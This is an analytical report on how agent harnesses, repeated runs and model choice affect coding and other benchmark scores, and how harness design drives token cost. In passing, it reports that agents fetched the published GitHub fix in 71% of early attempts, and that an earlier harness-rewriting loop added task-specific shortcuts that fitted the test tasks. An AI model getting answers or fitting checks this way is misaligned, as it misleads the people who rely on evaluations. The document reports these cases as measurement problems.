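LangChain, which sells software for building and monitoring agents, raised its coding agent's pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% without changing the model, GPT-5.2-Codex. The benchmark has 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line, and a test script checks each result. The gain moved the agent from just outside the top 30 on the leaderboard into the top five.

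*Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes the changes. The company's engineers studied records of failed runs and found that the agent most often wrote a solution, reread its code and stopped without testing it. They rewrote the instructions to require a plan and tests. They also added code that stops the agent when it is about to finish and reminds it to check its work against the task. The harness now lists nearby folders and installed tools at the start of a run, and suggests trying another approach after many edits to the same file.

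Some of this gain would not carry over to a customer's work. The new harness warns the agent when time is running out, which helps on a benchmark with strict time limits, but Trivedy acknowledges that real coding usually has none. With the model's highest reasoning setting throughout, the agent scored 53.9% because it often ran out of time. Using the next setting down raised the score to 63.6%, a gain of about ten points from a choice that almost any harness could offer. The final 66.5% came from using the highest setting for planning and final checks and the lower one in between. These are a vendor's own figures, from the same tasks its engineers had used to find the faults, and Trivedy doesn't give the number of runs.

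According to Zhang and colleagues, Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, raised one of its agents' success rate from 80% to 100% by cutting its tools from 15 to 2. This is also a company's account of its own product, and Zhang and colleagues don't give the number of tasks, so the increase could be a single extra success in five attempts. The result is consistent with the strong results of mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is the shell.

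### Leaving the redesign to an agent

Engineers can also use one agent to improve another's harness. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, to search for the harness with the highest expected score over a set of tasks, while the model that does the tasks stays the same.

In each round of the search, Claude Code starts with a folder that contains the code, scores and full run records of every harness tried so far. It looks through the folder for causes of failure and writes one or more new harnesses. A separate program then runs the new harnesses on the tasks and adds the results to the folder. A typical search tried about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds. In a text-classification experiment, the median accuracy of the new harnesses was 50.0% when Claude Code could read the full run records and 34.6% when it had only the earlier code and scores.

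On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the search produced a harness in which Opus 4.6 passed 76.4% of the tasks. In nine other harnesses on the public leaderboard, the same model scored between 58.0% and 81.8%. The lowest score was in Claude Code, which had done well with Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, so a harness's rank can depend on the benchmark as well as the model. The search itself added only 1.7 points to the 74.7% scored by Terminus-KIRA, the better of the two existing harnesses it started from.

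Lee and colleagues also searched for the new harness and tested it on the same 89 tasks, so it may partly fit those tasks. They checked its code for clues to specific tasks, but that can't rule out subtler fitting. In two other experiments, they kept the test problems separate. On text classification, the new harness beat the best earlier design by 7.7 points. On 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems, a harness that looked up solved examples raised the average accuracy of five models by 4.7 points over no look-up, but by only 1.3 points over an ordinary keyword search.

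Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, started with a harness whose only tool was the shell. GPT-5.4 did the tasks, analysed the failures and rewrote the harness. To test each edit, their loop, called AHE, requires the rewriting agent to name the tasks it expects the edit to fix and those it might break. After the next round of runs, the system compares these predictions with the results, and edits that did harm can be undone one file at a time.

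The pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 69.7% to 77.0% in ten rounds, which took about 32 hours. Codex scored 71.9%. About a third of the fixes the agent predicted came true, roughly five times the rate for random guesses, but it predicted only 11% of the tasks that its edits broke.

Lin and colleagues ran each task twice per round and reported the best harness of the ten rounds, scored on the tasks that had guided the search. Luck in one round could therefore account for some of the 7.3-point gain. When they reused the finished harness unchanged, the improvements carried over to other models much better than to other tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the benchmark used in the search, it added between 5.1 and 10.1 points for models from three other companies. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it scored 75.6% and the original one-tool harness 75.2%, a difference of two tasks.

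An earlier version of the loop fitted the harness too closely to the test tasks. In a post also called *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Liu describes running it on only 30 tasks. The resulting harness contained a shortcut for computing Fibonacci numbers and a ready-made procedure for one particular machine-learning library, which helped with individual test tasks but little else. The researchers reduced the problem by using all 89 tasks.

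These searches matter for the advantage claim because they make a good harness easier to match. If an agent can take a one-tool harness past Codex in a day and a half, even on a single benchmark, a rival may be able to match a competitor's pass rate without seeing its code. Much of the gain in AHE also came from something easy to copy, a long-term memory of 12 written lessons about awkward cases. When Lin and colleagues added only this memory to the original harness, the score rose to 75.3%. Adding only the new system prompt lowered the original score to 67.4%. ForgeCode, which has the top score for Opus 4.6 at 81.8%, may be harder to match. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that score from its public code and suspect that it depends on unpublished parts.

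### Biology, web browsing and everyday work

Harness effects are at least as large in some other kinds of work as they are in coding. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 146 problems in spatial biology, which measures what cells are doing at each point in a piece of tissue, and ran every problem three times. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 38.4% in a lightly modified mini-SWE-agent, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in a harness made by LatchBio.

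All the researchers work for LatchBio, so the company was testing its own harness on its own benchmark, but the statistical evidence is stronger than in most such cases. The 95% confidence interval for LatchBio's harness starts at 55.3%, where the interval for Claude Code ends. The intervals for Claude Code and the small harness overlap. LatchBio's lead was greatest in quality control, where the agent has to filter out bad data. Its harness scored 55.8% on those tasks, against 30.0% for Claude Code. Reasonable cut-offs for filtering depend on the instrument that produced the data, and a specialist company can build that kind of knowledge into a harness, while a general coding product may lack it.

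*SpatialBench* also shows a weaker model beating a stronger one with the help of a harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45.1% of the problems in Claude Code, more than the larger Opus 4.5 did in the small harness. When both ran in Claude Code, Opus led by only three points.

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 77 everyday tasks, such as finding a flat to rent or planning a trip. An AI judge scored the finished work, partly by checking claims against the web pages the agent cited. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, passed 13.0% of the tasks in Qwen Code, 20.8% in Pi, 22.1% in Goose and 32.5% in Codex.

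Codex's seemingly strong result came from an uneven comparison, in which Luna ran at high reasoning effort in Codex and at medium effort in the other three harnesses. Effort makes a big difference on this benchmark. With the larger GPT-6 Sol, Codex passed 28.6% of the tasks at medium effort and 39.0% at high, while Qwen Code passed 32.5% at medium. Among the three harnesses that ran Luna at medium effort, pass rates differed by up to 9 percentage points, or seven tasks out of 77, with one completed run per task. Part of that difference may come from runs that produced no valid output file. This happened in 7.1% of runs across six cheap set-ups, including Luna in these three harnesses, compared with 0.3% across four of the best set-ups. A harness could check for a valid file before it lets the agent stop.

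For web browsing, Guo and colleagues collected published results on WebArena, where agents use copies of shops, forums and other sites. GPT-4o's scores ranged from 19.2% to 54.6% across harnesses. The tests also differed in many other ways, including how many attempts and how much searching the agents were allowed, so the 35-point gap is best read as an upper limit on the harness's effect.

### When context is scarce

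None of these comparisons isolates a single part of the harness. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) comes closer by comparing two configurations of one harness. The control gave the model the full conversation in order. The other configuration kept the same record but shortened old tool results as the context window filled up, and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled.

Lewis tested both on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a context window of only 20,480 tokens and a limit of 480 seconds per attempt. The control solved 43 tasks and the other configuration solved 72. The average share of failing tests that the agent fixed rose from 28% to 49%. Three other models also improved without the harness being adjusted for them.

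With a wide context window, most of the advantage disappeared. *Same Model, Different Harness* reports similar results for the two configurations on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, although the new one stayed ahead on a third benchmark, FeatureBench. This makes sense, because shortening old text can help only when there is too much of it. The tight window was less than a tenth the size of the one Codex has with GPT models, so an ordinary repair job in a commercial product would rarely run so short of space, though a small model on a laptop or a frontier model on a very long job might.

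The result also suggests that if a harness is good because it works around a short context window, customers will have much less reason to buy it once a model has a longer window. Trivedy similarly thinks better models will probably make LangChain's safeguards against repeated edits unnecessary.

### How much a better model adds

The same question can be turned round by keeping the harness and changing the model. Guo and colleagues gathered results of this kind from public leaderboards and company reports:

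| Benchmark | Harness | Older model | Newer model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | SWE-agent with added tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 49.0% | Claude Opus 4, 73.2% | 24.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 52.8% | Claude Opus 4.5, 76.8% | 24.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminus 2 | GPT-5, 35.2% | GPT-5.3-Codex, 64.7% | 29.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Codex | GPT-5, 49.6% | GPT-5.5, 82.2% | 32.6 |

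They also looked at 20 models that had Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores in at least three harnesses. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 13.6 points, and the gap was at least 10 points for 14 of the 20 models. The median gap was about as large as the 13.3-point gain from moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 within Codex, and less than half as large as the gain from the whole series of upgrades from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

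Guo and colleagues stress that this evidence is observational. Teams choose their own prompts and settings, and many tune their harnesses to the benchmark. The gap between the best and worst results also tends to grow as more teams submit, even if the typical harness stays the same. Most buyers choose among a few popular products and would see a smaller difference.

The figures give rough support to Osmani's claim that a decent model in a great harness beats a great model in a bad one, but only when the models are close in ability. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 66.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in LangChain's redesigned harness, while the newer GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7% in Terminus 2. The gap between the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 was too large for the harness to close. Among the results that Lee and colleagues list, Haiku passed 37.6% of the benchmark in its best harness and Opus passed 58.0%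 in its worst. A harness maker can therefore make up for a model that is slightly behind, but probably not for one that is several releases behind.

On SWE-bench Verified, the score gap between harnesses appears to shrink as models improve. It was 20 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.4 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 taken together, excluding Anthropic's own harness. This may be partly because high scores leave less room for differences. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the gap was still 20.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so harnesses still matter for some kinds of work even with better models.

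Changing the harness tends to make less difference to scores in comparisons run by a single team than on leaderboards. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), researchers at Sentient Labs ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Scores differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest gap was clearly different from zero.

Two harnesses that solve the same number of tasks may still solve different ones. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) tested four small open-weight models in five harnesses on 413 coding issues. With a Qwen model, SWE-agent and a harness from DeepSeek solved almost the same number of issues, yet each solved dozens that the other missed. However, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that changing the harness altered about as many outcomes as running the same one again. The differences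 between SWE-agent and the DeepSeek harness may therefore reflect variation between runs, and a customer may gain no more from using both than from running one of them twice.

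## Experiments that compare a harness change with a repeated run

An agent's score varies from run to run, but most harness comparisons include only one or two runs of each model-harness pair, so part of any reported gain may be luck. The missing control is a *rerun*, a run repeated with nothing changed.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary when the same set-up is rerun. They tested three models in two harnesses, at two settings each, and ran each of the twelve set-ups ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within each set-up, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In one, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B scored between 21.4% and 26.4%. Someone who saw the low score first could have changed one line of the system prompt, rerun the test and reported a five-point gain, even if the change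 had no effect.

Models normally choose each token partly at random. One of the two settings removes that randomness by making the model always take the most likely token. The scores still varied, because tiny rounding differences in the computation can change which token ranks highest, and a single different token can lead to a different result. In one task, Qwen3-32B had to change Django, a web framework, so that programmers could loop over the pages of a long list. Two runs began with the same 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check", and their first commands differed. The first run looked in one file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole folder, read more of the code and passed.

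Total scores vary less between runs than this example suggests, because a rerun solves some tasks that the first run failed and fails some that it solved. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of its agent with GPT-4, which scored between 17.3% and 18.7%. The agent solved 32.7% of the tasks in at least one of the six runs.

### How large a gain has to be

Suppose two harnesses run the same *n* tasks. The first passes *b* tasks that the second fails, and the second passes *c* tasks that the first fails. Tasks with the same outcome in both cancel out, so the difference in pass rate is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. If the harnesses are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. Writing *q* for the share of tasks on which the two runs disagree, the standard error of the difference, which is roughly its typical size by chance, is:

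√(*q*/*n*)

If 13% of 45 tasks change outcome between two runs, the standard error of the difference in their scores is √(0.13/45), or about 5.4 points. With 445 tasks and the same share, it is about 1.7 points. Chance seldom produces a difference of more than two standard errors, so a gap between two single runs is weak evidence of a real difference unless it reaches about 11 points on the small set or 3.4 on the large one.

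Improvements are even harder to detect with small task sets. On 45 tasks, two runs disagree on about six. If all six favour the same harness, the probability of a result that one-sided by chance is 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3%, which is just below the usual 5% threshold. With five disagreements, the probability would be about 6% even if all five favoured the same harness, so the result could not meet the threshold. More runs help. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, it takes about nine runs of each agent on 500 tasks to reliably detect a true gain of two points, and about 36 runs to detect a gain of one.

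Some of the best-known gains are larger than chance differences between runs would be likely to produce. LangChain's redesign added 13.7 points on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Even if 26% of those tasks changed outcome between repeated runs, the standard error would be only 5.4 points. But Lee and colleagues' search improved on the better of its starting harnesses by only 1.7 points, or one or two tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

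### Seven models in three harnesses

Liu and Han tested harness changes and repeated runs in the same experiment. They ran seven models, six from Chinese companies plus Claude Opus 5.5, in three harnesses, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. They drew two sets of tasks from SWE-bench Verified. *hard45* contains the 45 tasks that annotators expected to take a human engineer more than an hour, and *pool447* contains the other 447 tasks that worked in their set-up, 445 of which they could score. They ran all seven models on *hard45* and four of them on *pool447*.

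The researchers cut off the agents' internet access after finding that the agent had downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of early attempts with the DeepSeek and Qwen models.

The numbers of hard tasks passed, out of 45 unless the table gives another total, were:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 of 44 | 19 of 43, 20 |
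| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

Each number comes from one run. No harness leads with every model, and the three harnesses' averages are within 1.5 points of one another. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent passed five more tasks than OpenCode in the first round, but in the second round all three harnesses each passed 24 tasks.

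The larger set allows a more precise comparison. It compares three pairs of harnesses on each of four models, and in eight of the twelve comparisons the data rule out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction (at 90% confidence). The other four all involve OpenCode and the two Qwen models. The average scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across the four models differed by 0.2 points, although Claude Code sends about twenty times as much fixed text with every step.

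When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash first ran in all three harnesses on this set, its best and worst scores were only 0.2 points apart. On the rerun, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, a gap that was statistically significant even after correction for multiple comparisons. A team that had done only the second run could have published that gap as a harness effect, but over both runs together it was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

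Liu and Han also counted the individual tasks whose outcome changed. At the median, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks, as did a change of harness, while a change of model changed 26%. Harnesses also didn't reliably win the same tasks in a second run, as they should if each were good at its own kind of task. On the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which exactly one of a pair of harnesses solved a task in each round. The same harness succeeded both times in five of these cases and the winner switched in seven, which is about what chance would give.

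There were two clear exceptions. OpenCode did worse in one and better in the other. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, it trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. Liu and Han trace this to OpenCode's limit of about 32,000 tokens on a single response. When the model reached the limit mid-reasoning, OpenCode did not ask it to continue. This ended 34 attempts, and 33 of them failed. Claude Code's responses hit its own limit in 52 attempts, but Claude Code prompted the model to continue and lost only one attempt to the limit.

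The explanation is plausible but not proven. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit and reran the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which could still be chance (*p* = 0.076). The gain from adding Claude Code's prompt to OpenCode was even less certain. If the explanation is right, a rival could close an 8-point gap by changing a setting.

The other exception was OpenCode's 14-point lead over mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. The lead appeared in both runs, so it is hard to dismiss. But it was the largest of 21 differences on that set, and the largest of many noisy differences tends to be exaggerated. On the bigger set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart with the same model.

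These results have two limits. Opus 5.5 passed between 93% and 95% of the larger set in every harness, which left little room for a better harness to score higher. Most of the evidence is also about repairing Python projects, though Liu and Han tested one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on two other kinds of work. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, they ruled out any gap of more than 2 points between harnesses. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

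The harness made a much bigger difference to cost, though again only with some models. With Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive cost three to four times as much as the cheapest. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in how many tasks they solved. Part of the reason is the length of the standing text, which is about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But the harness with the shortest standing text isn't always the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three. It took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and never shortened its history.

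### More tasks, more models and other kinds of work

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), at Scale AI and Reflection AI, reached a similar result on longer coding tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They checked the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, repaired or removed 480 of them, and kept 642. They then ran three open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode. Across the three harnesses, GLM-5.3 scored between 95.6% and 96.6%, and Kimi K3 between 96.0% and 97.7%. Inkling's scores varied more, from 84.1% in Pi to 89.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 91.6% in OpenCode.

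They also split up the variance in whether an attempt succeeded. The task accounted for 32% of it, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. The remaining 65% was mostly variation between runs on the same task. When each outcome is either pass or fail, even a large effect explains little of the variance. For example, the difference between two harnesses that scored 50% and 60% on the same tasks would account for just 1%. It is more informative to compare the harness's share with the model's, which was nine times as large.

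This result differs sharply from that of Zhang and colleagues, who attributed 88% of the variance to the harness and 3% to the model, mainly because the two studies chose different sets of models and harnesses. Zhang and colleagues' models were closely matched but their harnesses were not, while Dan and colleagues used three working harnesses and a model, Inkling, that was well behind the other two. Part of the gap also comes from Zhang and colleagues' formula, which uses average scores and leaves out the variation between individual attempts. But applying that formula to the nine averages in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* still gives about 80% for the model and 9% for the harness.

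*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on professional tasks in coding and other fields, such as moving a running cheetah from one video into another. According to Liu and Han's summary, scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model held fixed, and 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness held fixed. Twelve scores would be expected to span a wider range than five, by a factor of about 1.4 if both groups varied equally, but that explains only part of the difference. Most of the scores come from single runs, so variation between runs could also explain some of the 4.9 points.

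Harnesses had a larger effect in two benchmarks from November 2026. *ShellBench* (2026) tested everyday tasks, with three attempts at each. Among the 18 models that ran in all five harnesses, the typical gap between a model's best and worst harness was 8.3 points. In *OfficePrism* (2026), which covers business tasks, ten models ran in five harnesses, and the typical gap was 8.6 points. The largest gap was 15.4 points, for a Qwen model that scored between 53.6% and 69.0% depending on the harness.

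*ShellBench* gives enough detail to compare these gaps with the differences between repeated runs. Agents passed 59.9% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 26.5% all three times, so results were mixed on 33.4%. In a mixed set of three attempts, two of the three pairs disagree, so two runs would disagree on about 22% of all tasks, well above the 13% on Liu and Han's hard coding tasks. The totals imply about 300 tasks for each pairing of model and harness. If the attempts were independent, luck alone would put about 2.6 points between the highest and lowest scores of five equally good harnesses. The typical gap was three times that, so the harness does seem to matter on everyday tasks.

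But no harness was much better overall. The five harness averages in *ShellBench* ranged from 42.2% to 44.7%, so a harness that helped one model must have done less for another, much as OpenCode did in Liu and Han's experiment. The typical spread between models in the same harness was 47.9 points, but only 7.9 points among the five highest-scoring models. Changing the harness moved those five models' scores by 9.6 points. This fits the binding constraint thesis, which covers only models of similar ability. A buyer who has already narrowed the choice to a few leading models may gain as much from testing harnesses as from testing models.

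### Do model rankings survive a change of harness?

If the effect of a harness depends on the model, the best model in one harness may not be the best in another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, mainly using nearly 30,000 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 54 models and 13 harnesses on nine benchmarks.

A score between 0 and 1 measures how well two harnesses agree on the order of the same models. It ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce scientific results. A ranking made in one harness is therefore a good guide to the ranking in another on CORE-Bench Hard, but nearly useless on Online-Mind2Web. The estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks had only two or three harnesses, and the plausible range for Online-Mind2Web is 0.004 to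 0.577.

Adding tasks to a benchmark does little to fix this. Let *M* be the variance due to lasting differences between models, and *I* the variance that arises because some models suit some harnesses better. With *k* harnesses and an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of the model ranking approaches:

*M* / (*M* + *I*/*k*)

If *M* and *I* are equal, reliability cannot exceed 0.5 with one harness or 0.8 with four, however many tasks are run. Hardy and colleagues estimate from their data that even infinitely many tasks would add at most about 0.10 to the reliability of the model rankings.

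The same leaderboards ranked particular pairings of model and harness very reliably, with reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994. These rankings are useful to most customers, who buy a pairing, but less useful to a company such as Cursor, which has to decide which lab's models to put in its own harness.

### Thirty-five releases of one harness

Developers change their harnesses often. During the period studied in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026), Codex averaged 12.4 releases a week and OpenCode averaged 18. To find out whether such changes helped, the researchers ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source harness, twice each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using the same Qwen model throughout.

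The pass rate did not rise significantly across releases. It averaged 30.5%, and one of the earliest releases had the best score, 39%. The correlation between release order and score was 0.208, and a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about 23% of the time. The average number of tokens per task grew by more than 70%. One update, which rewrote the search tools and changed how the harness presents their results, raised token use by 52% without changing the pass rate. That update passed all of the project's automatic checks.

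Scores ranged from 23% to 39%, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the variation to real changes in the harness, but some of it is probably chance. Two runs of the same release gave different results on 12.3% of tasks. At that rate, running one release 35 times would produce scores spread over about 10 percentage points, compared with the 16 observed. A test with 50 tasks could also miss a small steady gain. Qwen Code started as a copy of Gemini CLI, so even its first releases had a working design, and the study provides little evidence of how much the initial engineering was worth.

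Liu and Han report a smaller result of the same kind for Claude Code, a leading commercial harness. Claude Opus 5 passed 34 of the 45 hard tasks with a release from September 2025, and 36, 35 and 35 in three runs with a release one year newer. A year of changes had no visible effect on this kind of work, although many of those changes will have been to permissions, interfaces and other things that a repair benchmark doesn't measure.

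### Why some published effects are so large

Other reports give gaps of 20, 30 or even 50 points, but many of the largest come from a harness that is badly connected to the test or was never meant for the job. Liu and Han cite a benchmark on which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code that links it to the test) and 73.4% with a full one. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) put four models in Aider, which is built for editing code, and asked them to write answers to engineering questions. All four did worse than in OpenCode, one of them by 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 34-point gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 between SWE-agent and the Princeton team's generalist harness is another example.

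A tight limit on context, output or time can also produce a large gap between two sound harnesses, as it did in Lewis's test with a very small context window. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger task set, the three harnesses Liu and Han tested all scored about 83%. When Liu and Han recounted the results as if every attempt over about 7,900 output tokens had failed, Claude Code scored 53.5% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%. Part of LangChain's gain on Terminal-Bench came from coping better with a time limit. A harness that uses less context, time or tokens may therefore be worth a lot, but mainly to customers who are short of them.

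Gaps on leaderboards also look larger than they should, because the best and worst scores are partly due to luck. That may partly explain why Sentient Labs found smaller gaps when it tested three harnesses itself.

Outside coding, though, some of the large effects of changing the harness are probably real. An agent that repairs code can do almost everything through the shell, and it can run the project's own tests to check whether it has succeeded. In web browsing and office work, the shell is less useful and there are fewer ready-made tests, so more depends on which tools the harness provides and how it checks the result. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) found that switching among the four harnesses included in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, changed one model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1.

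In an extreme case from the same paper, the harness did nearly all of a task that involved collecting trade records from an unreliable data service. It retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no model scored 96.8. When the researchers left retries, duplicates and submission to the models and checked the records against the right answers, scores ranged from 0.974 to zero. On a routine job like this, a harness with enough fixed rules can make the choice of model almost irrelevant.

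Several effects remain unexplained. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the open-weight model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% over ten runs in one harness and 34.9% over ten runs in the other, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Neither harness shortens old text, so context management can't be the reason. Inkling's poor results in Pi also have no obvious cause, since the other two models did about as well in Pi as in other harnesses.

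Claude Opus 4.5's 9.5-point gain from running in Claude Code on the original SWE-bench Pro is also hard to explain. If 13% of that benchmark's 731 tasks changed outcome, the standard error would be only 1.3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Agents probably didn't get the gain by looking up the published fixes either, because Claude models did so in only 4 of 445 attempts when Liu and Han allowed internet access. Faulty tasks may have contributed, given how many Dan and colleagues had to repair or remove, but nobody has rerun the comparison on the corrected set. It is quite possible that Claude Code did help that model by several points and that newer models no longer need the help.

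### Similar scores and copying

When harnesses from different makers get similar scores, one likely reason is that the makers have copied one another. Sun and colleagues describe Claude Code, Codex and the open-source harness OpenClaw as sharing the same broad design: a main loop, a modular system prompt, a common set of tools, agents that start other agents, and a way to shorten long histories. If a rival can reproduce the parts that affect the pass rate, a high pass rate won't give a harness's owner a lasting advantage.

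Mini-SWE-agent has almost none of these parts, yet it scored within a point of Claude Code on average in Liu and Han's tests. Another explanation, no better for the harness's owner, is that good models may now need so little help with repairing code that there is hardly anything worth copying. If copying is the main reason, the first company with a good harness for a new kind of work, such as accounting, should have a lead until others catch up, but if good models need little help in general, it may never have one.

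The fit between a harness and a particular model is the best candidate for a lasting difference in performance, since the repeatable gaps appeared there. A company that tested each new model and adjusted its harness to suit could stay several points ahead of one that didn't. But a fit found for one model may not carry over to the next, so the company would have to repeat the work with every release, and competitors with access to the same model could run the same tests.

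## What the harness does to the cost of a task

Two harnesses can solve the same number of tasks with the same model but cost the customer very different amounts, as Liu and Han found with some models in their tests. Much of the cost comes from the harness resending its fixed text and the whole conversation with every call to the model.

### How the bill adds up

Prompt caching makes this repetition much cheaper. The provider keeps the processed form of the text and reuses it if the next request begins with exactly the same text. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, give a formula for the cost of one call to the model. Adding up the calls gives the cost of a run with *N* steps:

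*C* = Σ (*rR*ₖ + *wW*ₖ + *uU*ₖ + *gG*ₖ), for *k* = 1 to *N*

At step *k*, the provider reads *R*ₖ input tokens from the cache, stores *W*ₖ new ones there and processes *U*ₖ without storing them. The model then generates *G*ₖ output tokens. The lowercase letters are the prices per token of each kind. For Claude Opus 5.5, a million tokens cost $0.20 to read from the cache, $5 to store there, $4 to process without storing and $20 to generate. These prices exclude a 10% surcharge that Park and colleagues paid their cloud provider.

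A harness's *preamble* is the text it sends ahead of the user's request. In July 2026 a software team called systima, in *Claude Code sends 33k tokens before reading the prompt; OpenCode sends 7k*, logged the requests that the two harnesses sent to Anthropic. If a task takes 40 steps in either harness, the preambles alone cost:

| Preamble | Tokens sent over 40 steps | Without caching | With caching |
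|---|---|---|---|
| 33,000 tokens | 1,320,000 | $5.28 | $0.42 |
| 7,000 tokens | 280,000 | $1.12 | $0.09 |
| Difference | 1,040,000 | $4.16 | $0.33 |

With caching, storing the 33,000 tokens once costs $0.165 and reading them back 39 times costs $0.257. The long preamble costs 4.7 times as much as the short one with or without caching, but caching cuts the difference from $4.16 to $0.33. If caching failed only in the harness with the short preamble, the short preamble would cost more than the long one, at $1.12 against $0.42.

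The 33,000 figure is relatively high. Park and colleagues counted about 12,800 tokens in a later version of Claude Code and 11,400 in Codex, though they used OpenAI's tokenizer, which gives different totals from Anthropic's.

Whether caching works depends partly on the order of the text in the prompt. If a harness put the current time at the top, that line would change at every step and the provider would have to process everything after it again. *The Harness Effect* (2026) describes a harness that puts the tool definitions, standing instructions and history first, and the current time, file lists and reminders last. In one test call, 7,876 of the 7,886 prompt tokens came from the cache.

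### History, extra steps and runaway agents

The preamble stays the same length during a run, but the history grows. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the harness sends 1.56 million tokens of history in total over 40 steps and 6.32 million over 80, about four times as many for twice the steps. With caching, the history costs $0.69 in the shorter run and $2.02 in the longer one.

Even a trivial step late in a run is therefore expensive. When the context holds 100,000 tokens, rereading them for a one-line file search costs $0.02, as much as generating 1,000 tokens of output. In real Claude Code and Codex sessions, which averaged more than 80 steps, Park and colleagues found that cached reads made up as much as 73% of the cost. Benchmark runs are usually shorter, so they tend to understate this share.

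Agents in Park and colleagues' benchmark runs later used only 27% of the tokens in tool results. Deleting the rest from the history can cost more than it saves, because editing old text invalidates the cache for everything after it. If a harness deletes 20,000 tokens from the start of a 100,000-token history, it saves $0.004 at each later step. But the provider has to store the other 80,000 tokens again, which costs $0.38 more than reading them from the cache. The run would need another 96 steps to recover that extra cost.

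Switching to a cheaper model halfway through a task causes the same problem, because the new model has nothing in its cache. Reading 100,000 cached tokens costs $0.02 on Opus 5.5, while processing them from scratch on the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $0.20. *TurnCost* (2026) points out that the savings claimed for three published methods of switching models mid-task don't account for this extra cost.

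An agent can start subagents to work on parts of a task, but each needs its own preamble and may read the same files again. If seven start at once with 33,000 tokens each and the text is not cached for any of them, the preambles cost $1.16 in total. If the first request's text is cached before the others start, the total is $0.20. One user who commented on systima's measurements said that Claude Code had launched seven subagents and used up his allowance before any finished, although a single agent could do the same job without trouble. But subagents also keep their searches out of the main agent's history, which can save money in a long session.

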